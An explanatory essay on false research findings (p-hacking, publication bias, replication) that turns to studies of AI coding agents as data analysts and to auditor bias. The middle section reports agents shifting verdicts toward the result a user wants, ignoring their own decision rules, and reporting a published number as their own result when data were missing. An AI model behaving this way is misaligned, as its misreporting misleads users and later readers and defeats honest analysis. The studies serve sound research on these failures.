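A teacher who drills pupils in the format of an exam knows what the drilling is for. If misleading results always required such knowledge, an AI system with no wish to mislead would be fairly safe whatever its training rewarded. Science is a good place to check whether they do, because statisticians can calculate how many false findings a method should produce, and other laboratories can repeat the studies.

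### What a p-value promises

Someone tosses a coin 20 times, gets 15 heads and wonders whether the coin is biased. A fair coin gives a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 4% of the time. That 4% is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result where no effect exists.

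A 5% significance threshold limits false positives to one in twenty among tests of effects that don't exist. The share of significant results that are false can be higher, because it also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a 5% false-positive rate left 36% of findings false. The one-in-twenty limit holds only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

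### Four small choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, tested what happens when researchers have some freedom in how they analyse their data. They generated 15,000 samples of random numbers, which contained no real effect, and analysed each as a flexible researcher might. The basic simulated experiment compared two groups of 20 people.

| What the researcher is free to do | False-positive rate |
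|---|---|
| Nothing (one planned test) | 5% |
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any two, or look for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Choose outcomes and add people | 14.4% |
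| Choose outcomes, add people and use gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each of these choices has a small effect alone, but combining them multiplies the number of possible analyses. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four ways of comparing the conditions make 72. Many of these analyses overlap, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 60%, roughly the same as for 18 independent tests (1 − 0.95^18 ≈ 0.60). A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. With all four choices available, 21.5% of the samples gave a p-value below 0.01, when only 1% should.

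Checking the results more often produces more false positives. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding one person to each group, and stops at significance or at 50 per group will find a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. Colleagues who knowingly did this often told Simmons and his coauthors, mistakenly, that it had a trivial effect on false positives.

To show how far this could go, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment and "found" that a song makes people younger. Students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.04). Every statement in this account was true, but it left out a third group, who heard a children's song, and about a dozen other questions the students answered. The researchers had also checked the results after roughly every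 ten participants. The effect was significant only when they adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

Simmons and colleagues knew that the finding was absurd, but they think ordinary researchers reach false findings through motivated reasoning, because many decisions have no single right answer. In about 30 psychology articles that measured reaction times, they found that researchers discarded responses as "too slow" above cut-offs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these cut-offs is defensible, so a researcher who hopes for a significant result can sincerely conclude that the one that produces it is right. The simulations show how much damage such choices could do, but not how often researchers make them.

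### One test can be too many

Many researchers say, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that running only one doesn't protect them from false positives if different data would have led them to a different analysis.

Suppose a researcher studies a training course that has no effect. The averages show a bigger difference among men than among women, which seems reasonable because the men had more to learn. The researcher tests only the men's difference for statistical significance and reports the result. If the women had shown the bigger difference, the researcher would have tested theirs instead and found an equally good reason. A false positive therefore occurs whenever either group's difference would have been significant. With groups of equal size, the rate is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%, the same as if the researcher had tested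 both groups and hidden the worse result.

The usual correction for running many tests is to divide the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. That doesn't help here, because nobody can count the tests a researcher would have run if the data had been different. The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values said that readers need to know how many analyses the researchers conducted. Gelman (2016) agreed but thought this was not enough, for a similar reason.

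Two studies in the same psychology journal in 2013 show how researchers' choices of analysis can differ. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all the other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting intentions, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. They reported opposite effects in single and married women, whereas Beall and Tracy reported one effect for all women. Gelman and Loken point out that a pattern in pink alone, or only among older women, would also have fit Beall and Tracy's theory.

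Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this, but the hypothesis didn't settle which shades, days or women to count. They make the same argument against the psychologist Daryl Bem, whose 2011 experiments seemed to show that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures. Bem had predicted the effect, but if the students had done significantly worse than chance with those pictures, the theory could have explained that too, since arousal might interfere with precognition.

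The weak point of this argument is that it concerns what people would have done. A researcher who would have run the same analysis on any data can't prove it unless they registered the plan beforehand. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in Nature in 2026, provides more direct evidence that competent analysts analyse the same data differently. It covers 100 studies, and at least five people independently reanalysed each one. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, 457 analysts took part. Only 34% of their reanalyses gave practically the same effect size as the original. 74% reached the same conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

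The analysts presumably had little to gain from a positive result, so the spread in their results shows how much honest judgement can change a finding. It doesn't show that the original researchers reached significance this way. Most of the conclusions also held up, which is a better record than the 60.7% in the simulations might suggest.

### When most hypotheses are true

The simulation result alarmed psychologists because, as Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) recalls, it seemed to suggest that most published findings in the field could be false. But 60.7% is the chance of a significant result when no effect exists. The share of significant findings that are false also depends on how often researchers test for effects that don't exist. The table below gives that share, assuming studies detect 80% of true effects.

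| True hypotheses among those tested | One planned test | Two freedoms (outcomes and sample size) | All four freedoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 62% | 87% |
| 1 in 2 | 6% | 15% | 43% |
| 9 in 10 | 1% | 2% | 8% |

Flexible analysis would also detect more of the true effects, so the last two columns are somewhat too high. P-hacking does only modest harm in a field where nine in ten hypotheses are true. Gelman and Loken similarly say that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem if effects and samples were large and measurements precise.

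That is a fair objection to condemning every flexible analysis, but its conditions often don't hold when researchers are most tempted to be flexible. People look for another analysis when the first one fails, and it fails most often when the effect is small or absent. A true hypothesis also doesn't guarantee an accurate result. If a treatment improves some measure by 0.2 standard deviations, a study with 20 people per group reaches significance only if the observed difference is at least about 0.64. Every significant estimate in the right direction will be more than three times the true effect.

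### Honest studies, misleading journals

Publication bias can mislead readers even when every researcher plans one test and reports it accurately. If 20 teams each run one such test of a useless treatment, on average one will get a significant result. If only that team publishes, readers see one sound study in favour of the treatment and none against it. In 1979 Robert Rosenthal named this the file drawer problem because the other results stay in researchers' file drawers.

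Normally nobody can count the studies that go unpublished. Drug trials are an exception, because companies seeking approval in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and specify the analysis in advance. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them.

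| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor reading the journals would have found 94% of the trials positive, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The unpublished trials alone would have raised the positive share from 51% to 73%, even if every published article had agreed with the FDA. The other 21 points came from 11 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable but that were published as positive. None of the 11 had a significant result on its planned main outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a better one.

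The drugs beat a placebo by 0.31 standard deviations across all the trials, compared with 0.41 in the journals. The literature therefore exaggerated a modest benefit, as one would expect when the hypothesis is true. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether authors and sponsors had held trials back or journals had turned them down. The study is good evidence of the size of the bias, but because the sponsors had drugs to sell, it does little to show that the bias arose without anyone intending to mislead.

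Even a negative result that reaches a journal may not look negative. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, a study of 105 antidepressant trials, found 15 negative trials whose journal articles reported the main result as negative. Five of these articles still had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked.

Publication bias in antidepressant trials has since shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10.

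### Results nobody wrote up

Social scientists seldom have a product to sell. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed 221 survey experiments from an American programme that pays for studies on representative samples. Other researchers reviewed every proposal before the data came in, and the programme required samples large enough to detect the expected effect, so poor quality is unlikely to explain which ones were published.

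About 60% of the studies that supported their hypotheses appeared in print, compared with 20% of those that mostly failed to support them (null results). The main obstacle came before submission to journals, because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication.

Franco and colleagues also categorized emails from 26 researchers who had abandoned null results. Fifteen thought such a result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had prioritized other projects. Time's report on the study described dropping an experiment that hasn't worked out as neither fraudulent nor unethical. This seems right for any single study, but it does harm when later teams, unaware that someone has already tried the idea, repeat it until one of them gets a positive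 result by chance.

Two researchers in the sample went further after their studies failed, publishing papers that supported the original hypotheses with data from smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. They may have believed that their first studies were flawed, but readers of those papers would have seen only the weaker evidence.

*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* followed later projects in the same programme and found that researchers still leave null results unwritten, but substantially less often than in the previous decade. Journals accept registered reports before the results are known, so researchers who use them would no longer have to leave null results unwritten for fear of rejection.

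### What happened when others repeated the studies

Flexible analysis and publication bias are both reasons to expect many published effects to shrink or vanish when somebody repeats the study. In the early 2010s the Open Science Collaboration, led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, repeated 100 psychology studies. The new results matched the originals 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026), and between 36% and 47% of the time by other criteria.

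A much broader project reported its results in April 2026, also in Nature. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* covers 164 papers from 54 journals in fields including economics, education and political science. Replications of 49% of the papers gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 means that one variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in another, and a correlation of 0.10 means 1%.

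Most of the replications had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so low statistical power doesn't explain these failures. But the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen ways of judging success. The sample was also not quite random, because some studies were easier to repeat than others.

A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original was a false positive. If an effect doesn't exist, a new study should find a significant result in the opposite direction only about 2.5% of the time. This happened for almost 10% of the papers, so some of the failures probably reflect real differences between the old and new studies, such as the people, the place or the year.

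Laboratory biology doesn't seem to do better. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 56 laboratories repeated experiments that used three common methods. An independent committee accepted 96 of the 143 replications as valid, and these covered 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% of those experiments replicated, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were typically 60% larger than the new ones. The committee rejected about a third of the attempts, which suggests that experiments are hard to repeat properly even when that is the project's whole purpose.

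All these projects measure how reliable the findings were. A false finding fails to replicate whether or not its author was honest, so estimating how much of the problem came from honest researchers requires other evidence.

### How much of it is innocent?

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed behavioural scientists about their research practices, giving them incentives to tell the truth. In an early version of the survey, which Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. This is one of the four freedoms in the simulations, and the figure suggests that such practices are common and that few people regard them as shameful.

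But the figure counts everyone who has ever done this, whether once or in every study. If every researcher has run 20 studies, and 70% of researchers looked early in just one of theirs, the practice affects 3.5% of all studies. If that 70% looked early every time, it affects 70%. Looking early can also be legitimate, since many medical trials plan interim checks and use a stricter threshold to allow for them. The survey therefore supports the claim that many researchers have looked early, but it can't be used to estimate how many findings this has made unreliable.

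Gelman thinks the main problem is that researchers fool themselves. Brian Wansink, an expert on eating behaviour, resigned from Cornell University after a misconduct investigation, and Gelman warns against treating his case as typical. If people associate bad statistics with cheating, researchers who know they don't cheat will assume their own work is fine.

A commenter on that post described a less innocent case. Writing as a researcher who needed publications, the commenter said they avoided learning more statistics because it would only get in the way, and claimed that everyone else did the same. Another reader suspected the commenter was playing devil's advocate. A researcher who did behave this way would never fake a number and could truthfully deny knowing that an analysis was wrong, but would have deliberately avoided finding out. Surveys can't easily distinguish this from honest ignorance.

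Nobody has a good estimate of how the blame divides between ignorance, self-deception and deliberate cheating, but we don't need one to show that honest researchers can do damage. The researcher who tested only the men doubled the false-positive rate with a single sincere analysis. If 20 honest teams test the same false hypothesis, and the 19 that find nothing move on to other projects without publishing, the one team that finds an effect can mislead the field.

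### A judge who sees only the finished work

Publication bias is the closest parallel here to AI training. Journal reviewers decide whether to accept a finished paper, and a reward model scores a finished answer. Both judgments leave out what the author tried and dropped, unless the work mentions it, and the selection happens even if the author didn't intend it. The resemblance is closest when developers generate many answers and keep only the one with the highest score.

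If a system makes 20 independent attempts to find an effect that doesn't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. A judge who knew about all 20 could require a p-value below 0.0025, which would bring the chance of any false positive under 5%. A judge who sees only the best attempt can't distinguish it from a single planned test. Showing only the best attempt does no harm when the finished work is enough to prove itself correct, as with a proof in Lean.

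The comparison is looser in two respects. First, an unpublished null result does not directly change the researcher's methods, whereas in reinforcement learning a low score makes similar answers less likely. Publication bias therefore resembles a single round of filtering more than a whole course of training. Second, most of the null results that Franco and colleagues traced never reached a reviewer, because the researchers who got them guessed what reviewers wanted. The AI counterpart would be a model that had learned to leave out disappointing results before anyone scored its answer.

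Discarded attempts are easier to recover from an AI system than from a researcher, because a developer can log every analysis a model runs, including those missing from its final report. Such a log would resemble the FDA's files, which contained the 22 negative or questionable trials that never reached a journal.

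## AI data analysts: do they p-hack?

Researchers now hand whole analyses to AI agents, which choose a method, write and run the code, and draft the conclusion. An agent can pick up from its instructions which result somebody wants, even though it has no job to keep or theory of its own to defend. If misleading findings came only from personal stakes, agents should produce fewer of them than people do. Experimenters can test whether hints about the wanted result affect an agent's findings by giving fresh copies of the agent the same data and changing one sentence of the request.

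Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, ran 640 sessions with coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They used four published studies that had found little or no effect, and varied how they framed the task and how hard they pressed for a significant result. An honest analysis of such data should usually find little, so a large significant effect suggests that the agent searched for one. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, summarise such research as finding that agents usually behave consistently under ordinary instructions, but may not when the instructions present trying many specifications as a valid way to explore the data.

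Such a request resembles good practice, because careful researchers also run many versions of an analysis, though they report all of them.

Testing agents on invented data avoids two problems with published studies. An agent may have read the paper during training, and a published null result doesn't prove that no effect exists.

### Hospital prices with a known answer

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. The simulated mergers eventually raised prices by 7 to 10% in three departments and had no effect in the other three. The average rise by the end was about 4.2%. A sound but basic analysis gives about 2%, because its average includes the months before the increases had built up.

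Allen and Peterson gave fourteen models the data with one of three requests. In the first, they asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The second began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and in the third they asked the model to show that hospitals did not. The requests were otherwise identical. They ran each combination of model and request 15 or 30 times, then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 analyses in total.

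The models that came closest to the truth under the neutral request often changed their estimates most when the user wanted to show no increase. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply. Allen and Peterson suggest that skill itself may be the reason, because a better analyst sees more defensible methods to choose from and is quicker to notice what the user hopes for. One could equally have expected a better analyst to recognise that the user's hopes are irrelevant.

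The evidence that these models' estimates shifted is stronger than the evidence that skill caused the shift. Allen and Peterson measure the shift as a fraction of the neutral estimate. A model whose estimate falls from 2% to 0.5% has a shift of 0.75, while one whose estimate falls from 12% to 10.5% has a shift of about 0.13, though both fell by 1.5 percentage points. In the three departments with no true effect, an accurate estimate is close to zero, so a tiny change is a large fraction of it. The measure itself therefore creates some of the trade-off. A separate score for the quality of each analysis, which doesn't involve this division, also fell most for the leading models, though they started highest and had the most room to fall.

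The measure also doesn't distinguish a change in method from a change in interpretation. When a model concluded that there was "no effect", Allen and Peterson counted its estimate as zero. A model that ran the same regression as before and got the same 1.8%, but now dismissed it as insignificant, would be scored as if its estimate had changed. Some methods did change. Models were generally most likely to use an appropriate control for lasting differences between hospitals when the request was neutral. The few analyses that allowed for a delayed price rise came mostly from leading models under pressure to find an increase. Allowing for the delay makes the estimate larger and is also correct in this dataset, so the pressure sometimes led a model to a better method.

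### Choosing a method and drawing a verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated two steps that Allen and Peterson's measure combines. The first is the choice of method: which countries to include, what to control for and which statistical model to fit. The second is the verdict, in which the analyst decides whether the estimates support the hypothesis. Variety in methods is useful because it shows how much a result depends on the method. The analyst needs to be disciplined about the verdict, preferably by following a rule written down beforehand, such as "supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant". Without a rule, an analyst with a wide range of estimates can choose the conclusion.

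Alizadeh and colleagues asked two AI agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already answered from the same survey data. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the task 20 times. Under neutral instructions, the agents varied their methods at least as much as people did. Claude Code fitted about 53 statistical models per run and Codex about 18, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. Most of the agents' estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and they were broadly similar to the humans' estimates.

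*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues), a fuller account of the experiment, reports two further sets of 20 runs per agent. In one, the instructions described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support and who favours tougher immigration laws. In the other, they told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

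| Instructions | Claude Code: estimates significantly favouring the hypothesis | Claude Code: runs concluding "supported" | Codex: estimates significantly favouring the hypothesis | Codex: runs concluding "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 19% | 10% | 23% | 15% |
| Stated belief | 19% | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| Select matching results | 26% | 90% | 25% | 25% |

When told to select matching results, Claude Code changed its verdict in most runs, but its estimates changed little. Someone who checked only the estimates would have thought the instruction had almost no effect. Codex barely responded to the instruction.

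The methods did change slightly, however. Claude Code used clustered standard errors in 36% of its models under neutral instructions and 19% when told to select. These errors usually widen the margin of error when many respondents come from the same country, so dropping them makes significance easier to reach. Favourable estimates rose from 19% to 26%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 20 runs, but that is only weak evidence of no effect. The same is true of the stated belief, where Claude Code supported the hypothesis in five runs instead of two.

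Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for deciding whether the hypothesis was supported. When it was told to select, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. But by their counts, missing rules are only part of the explanation. Since 18 of these 20 runs ended in support, at least 6 of the 8 with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 under neutral instructions. In three runs the agent loosened its standard, for instance by deciding afterwards that 16 of 18 estimates pointing the right way was enough. Only two conclusions quoted the plan's rule, down from ten, so in other runs the agent seems to have written a rule and then ignored it.

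An agent that never skews its analysis can still help its user p-hack. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in one in ten neutral runs, so a user who starts enough runs will probably get a supportive report to publish, and every sentence in it may be honest. This is the file drawer problem again, except that one person can produce all the unpublished results in an afternoon. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a safeguard: committing to an analysis that will use a language model nobody has released yet.

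### Beliefs, encouragement and an auditor

Twenty runs on one question can't show how general any of this is. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether television news makes people's policy views match their ideology more closely. The instructions ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible, through neutral wording, to openly encouraging the models to look for evidence supporting it.

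Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, but encouraging a search had a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most encouraging instructions by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. All four models moved in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that stating a belief has less effect than asking for a result.

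It is less clear whether people behave the same way. Bertran and colleagues cite the original study of the 73 teams, in which researchers' beliefs about immigration were only weakly connected with their findings. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a later reanalysis of the same data, which found that the researchers' beliefs helped predict their methods and conclusions. Nobody told the human teams to select favourable results. A junior researcher whose supervisor told them to might comply as readily as Claude Code did, so these experiments can't show that agents are more pliable than people.

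Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full record of each session, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 23% of analyses done under neutral instructions and 57% of those done under the strongest encouragement. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between instructions but didn't close it. Some of the remaining gap may come from methods that are each defensible, which an auditor looking at one analysis at a time has no reason to reject. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models doing the analyses, so it might miss mistakes it tends to make itself.

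### Following an instruction or bending the evidence

When a user asks for the results that best match a hypothesis, an agent that selects them is following instructions. It could avoid misleading anyone by reporting that it ran 50 statistical models, that 13 favoured the hypothesis and that the evidence as a whole doesn't support it. Allen and Peterson similarly allow a helpful model to present a finding charitably, add caveats or suggest other analyses, as long as its estimate and its judgement of significance follow from the data. Claude Code went beyond this when it declared the hypothesis supported on estimates much like those that had led it to the opposite conclusion. The user who gave the instruction is unlikely to be deceived, but later readers of the conclusion might be.

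Even so, a verdict on immigration involves judgement, so someone could defend a lenient one, whereas an agent can't defend giving an answer when the data needed for it are missing. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues built a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers, in which an agent had to rerun the original code and report a particular result. The data were unavailable for ten tasks, and the researchers instructed the agent to answer "No Data" in such cases. They ran every task three times, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The table shows how often each agent correctly reported that the data were missing.

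| Agent | Code and data only | With the published paper | With the paper and a request to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63% | 70% |
| Codex | 100% | 90% | 60% |

When the agents got these tasks wrong, they tended to report a number from the paper as a result of their own analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last column to the request to match the published findings. That seems right for Codex, which scored 90% with the paper alone. But Claude Code's score had already fallen to 63% with the paper alone, and it was higher by two attempts in thirty when the request was added. Having the expected answer available was enough to lower Claude Code's score, which makes this the clearest case in these studies of an agent misreporting evidence without anyone pressing it to, although it rests on only ten tasks.

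The request to match the paper also helped. With the paper alone, Codex produced no answer on 12% of all tasks, often because of missing software or broken file paths. With the request, that fell to 0.5%, perhaps because having a target made it keep trying. A developer who rewarded agents for reaching the published number would therefore see real improvement on most tasks, but also more invented answers on the few where they should have stopped.

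Codex was the steadier agent on the immigration question and the more easily swayed one here, though the two experiments used different versions of it. Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, and a result for one version doesn't reliably predict the result for the next. The pressure was also artificial, because experimenters wrote it into the instructions. "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" is an ordinary thing for a researcher to type, but few would openly ask for p-hacking. Nobody has measured how often real requests favor a particular result, or how far agents follow them over weeks of work on a project.

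### Mistakes that nobody asked for

AI analysts can reach wrong conclusions even without pressure to find a particular result. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 425 questions from economics, biology and medicine, each with a dataset and a checked answer, and no hint about which result anyone wanted. The agents often chose an unsuitable test. In one task, on whether tumours with more mutations are also purer samples, a few extreme cases distorted the data. GPT-5.4 noticed them but still used a method that is sensitive to them, and reported a highly significant link. A test that uses only the order of the values found none.

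A reader of that report would see clean code and a small p-value, just as with a p-hacked result. An experimenter therefore needs a neutral condition for comparison to show that an agent distorts the evidence, and all the studies of pressure above included one. Someone who receives a single AI analysis has no such comparison unless they rerun the analysis with the opposite wish in the instructions.

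None of the studies of pressure shows why agents respond to wishes when they have nothing to gain. Allen and Peterson suggest two sources. Human raters may have preferred answers that agreed with them, so training for approval favoured agreement. The text models imitate also contains plenty of motivated reasoning. Ordinary training to follow instructions could also produce much of the effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different rewards and give them all the same data to analyse.

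Miao and colleagues did change what training rewarded, but to reduce mistakes, not to test the effect of pressure. They generated 8,642 practice tasks from simulated data, so that a program could work out the right p-value. They first trained a small model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for getting close to that p-value and drawing the right conclusion. Its success rate on the 425 questions was about 21% higher in relative terms than that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, and it also beat GPT-5.4. The reward was a proxy close to the goal, and optimizing for it produced better analysis.

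That reward depends on each dataset having one agreed analysis, which the immigration question lacks. For such questions, a developer could reward an agent for reaching the same estimate whichever result the user hopes for, in line with Allen and Peterson's proposal to train for stability under pressure. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but an agent that made the same mistake every time would still get the full reward.

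## Auditors, consultants and AI assistants: pleasing the client

The AI analysts in those experiments leaned towards the result a user wanted, although the user, unlike an auditor's client, could neither pay nor dismiss them. If money is what biases auditors, an AI assistant that earns nothing by flattery should be easier to keep honest. But removing the money won't help as much if working on somebody's behalf is enough to bias judgement.

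### Who hires the auditor

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) described auditors as "hired, paid, and even fired by the organizations that they audit". In the United States, the auditor now reports to a committee of the company's directors instead of to the managers who prepared the accounts, but that committee is still part of the company being audited.

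In their 2002 *Harvard Business Review* article *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that most bad audits come from unconscious bias, a form of motivated reasoning, rather than from corruption. Auditors are prone to this bias because the rules leave many items to their judgement, such as the value of an asset that nobody trades, and they have reasons to stay on good terms with the client. They rarely have to produce figures themselves, only accept or reject the client's, and the investors who would be hurt by a wrong decision are strangers to them. An auditor who let a small problem pass last year also has to admit it to object this year, so a series of honest mistakes can end in deliberate concealment.

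In *Unconscious Bias Not Corruption Causes Bad Audits*, an interview with Moore, Berry sums up part of the argument differently, writing that few accountants will bite the hand that feeds them. That sounds more like calculation than bias. Heavier penalties should restrain a calculating auditor, but they can't deter a bias the auditor hasn't noticed, which is why the 2002 article rejects them. According to a summary by the accounting scholar James R. Martin, the article also doubts two milder reforms, disclosure of conflicts of interest and stricter standards. Investors who learn of a conflict can't tell how far to discount the auditor's opinion, and disclosure may even make the auditor more biased. Stricter standards are unlikely to help because very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgements.

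### Approving accounts for two different clients

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the argument on 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which a company had stretched the accounting rules on a difficult item, such as research costs. Half read that the company had hired them, and the others that they were working for an outside investor considering investing in the company. Auditors working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, and those working for the investor approved 21%.

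Nine auditors asked to have their answers left out, and with the remaining 130, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. But the conditions made any difference hard to detect. No money was at stake, and the auditors did not meet a client. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". All the auditors had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that its fate would reflect on them.

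The experiment also tested whether bias arises because auditors only have to endorse somebody else's figure. Half of them worked out the right accounting for themselves before judging the company's version. The order of the questions made no difference, although this group should have favoured the client less if endorsement were the problem.

These auditors may have approved more accounts because they thought an external auditor should give the client some leeway, not because they misjudged the accounts. To separate what people believed from what they said to please a client, Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments, each with 112 people from outside the profession. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. The advisers first reported openly to their clients, then gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter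 saw. They earned an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million.

In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Advisers received a fixed fee, a payment that depended on how well the client did, or a smaller fee plus whatever "future business" the client chose to award afterwards. The kind of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. Even advisers on a fixed fee were biased, although favouring the client gained them nothing and could have lost them a bonus.

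The advisers also underestimated how much their role affected their estimates. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's. In the other experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, and the gap between the two sides was still about $5 million. More than half of those advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the panel, but only a quarter were.

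The experiment had only nine or ten advisers for each combination of role and pay, so it could have missed a considerable effect of money. Some of the bias may also have come from the client's own valuation, which the adviser had read first, though the gap between the two sides remained after Moore and colleagues allowed for that. The results do show that a person can favour a client in private, with a reason to be accurate and no fee at stake. However, the $3 bonus for accuracy was a much weaker incentive than an auditor's risk of losing a career.

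### Reputation and the threat of ruin

Many economists expect auditors to stay honest to protect their reputations. A company pays for an audit partly because lenders and investors charge it less when they trust its accounts, and they trust only auditors with a good reputation. An audit firm that approves misleading accounts to please one client therefore risks its income from all the others.

Suppose a firm has 200 clients of equal size, and one of them will leave unless the firm accepts doubtful accounts. Refusing costs the firm one fee. Accepting costs it all 200 if the truth comes out and every client leaves, so the firm gains by accepting only if the chance of that is below 1 in 200. This strongly restrains the firm, but it has much less effect on a partner who depends entirely on that client. The partner is certain to lose all their business by refusing, but loses it by accepting only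 if somebody finds out. A firm that relies on its reputation therefore has to stop its own partners from accepting doubtful accounts to keep their clients.

Arthur Andersen's collapse is evidence that the threat is real, but the threat didn't deter Andersen. Official fines are small compared with fees. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) puts the main American audit regulator's penalties against auditors in 2025 at $17.6 million in total, about a third of what Enron alone had paid Andersen in 2000. Investors' lawsuits can cost a firm far more, but only after somebody notices a failure.

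A reputation for leniency can also bring an auditor business, if the people who choose the auditor want a lenient one and nobody who uses the report pays more for an honest one. That was the situation in Gujarat, India, where a randomized trial tested what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

### Pollution readings in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to hire an outside firm to measure their emissions. The auditor visits three times a year and reports to the state's pollution control board. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can strike off firms that file inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements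 they reported.

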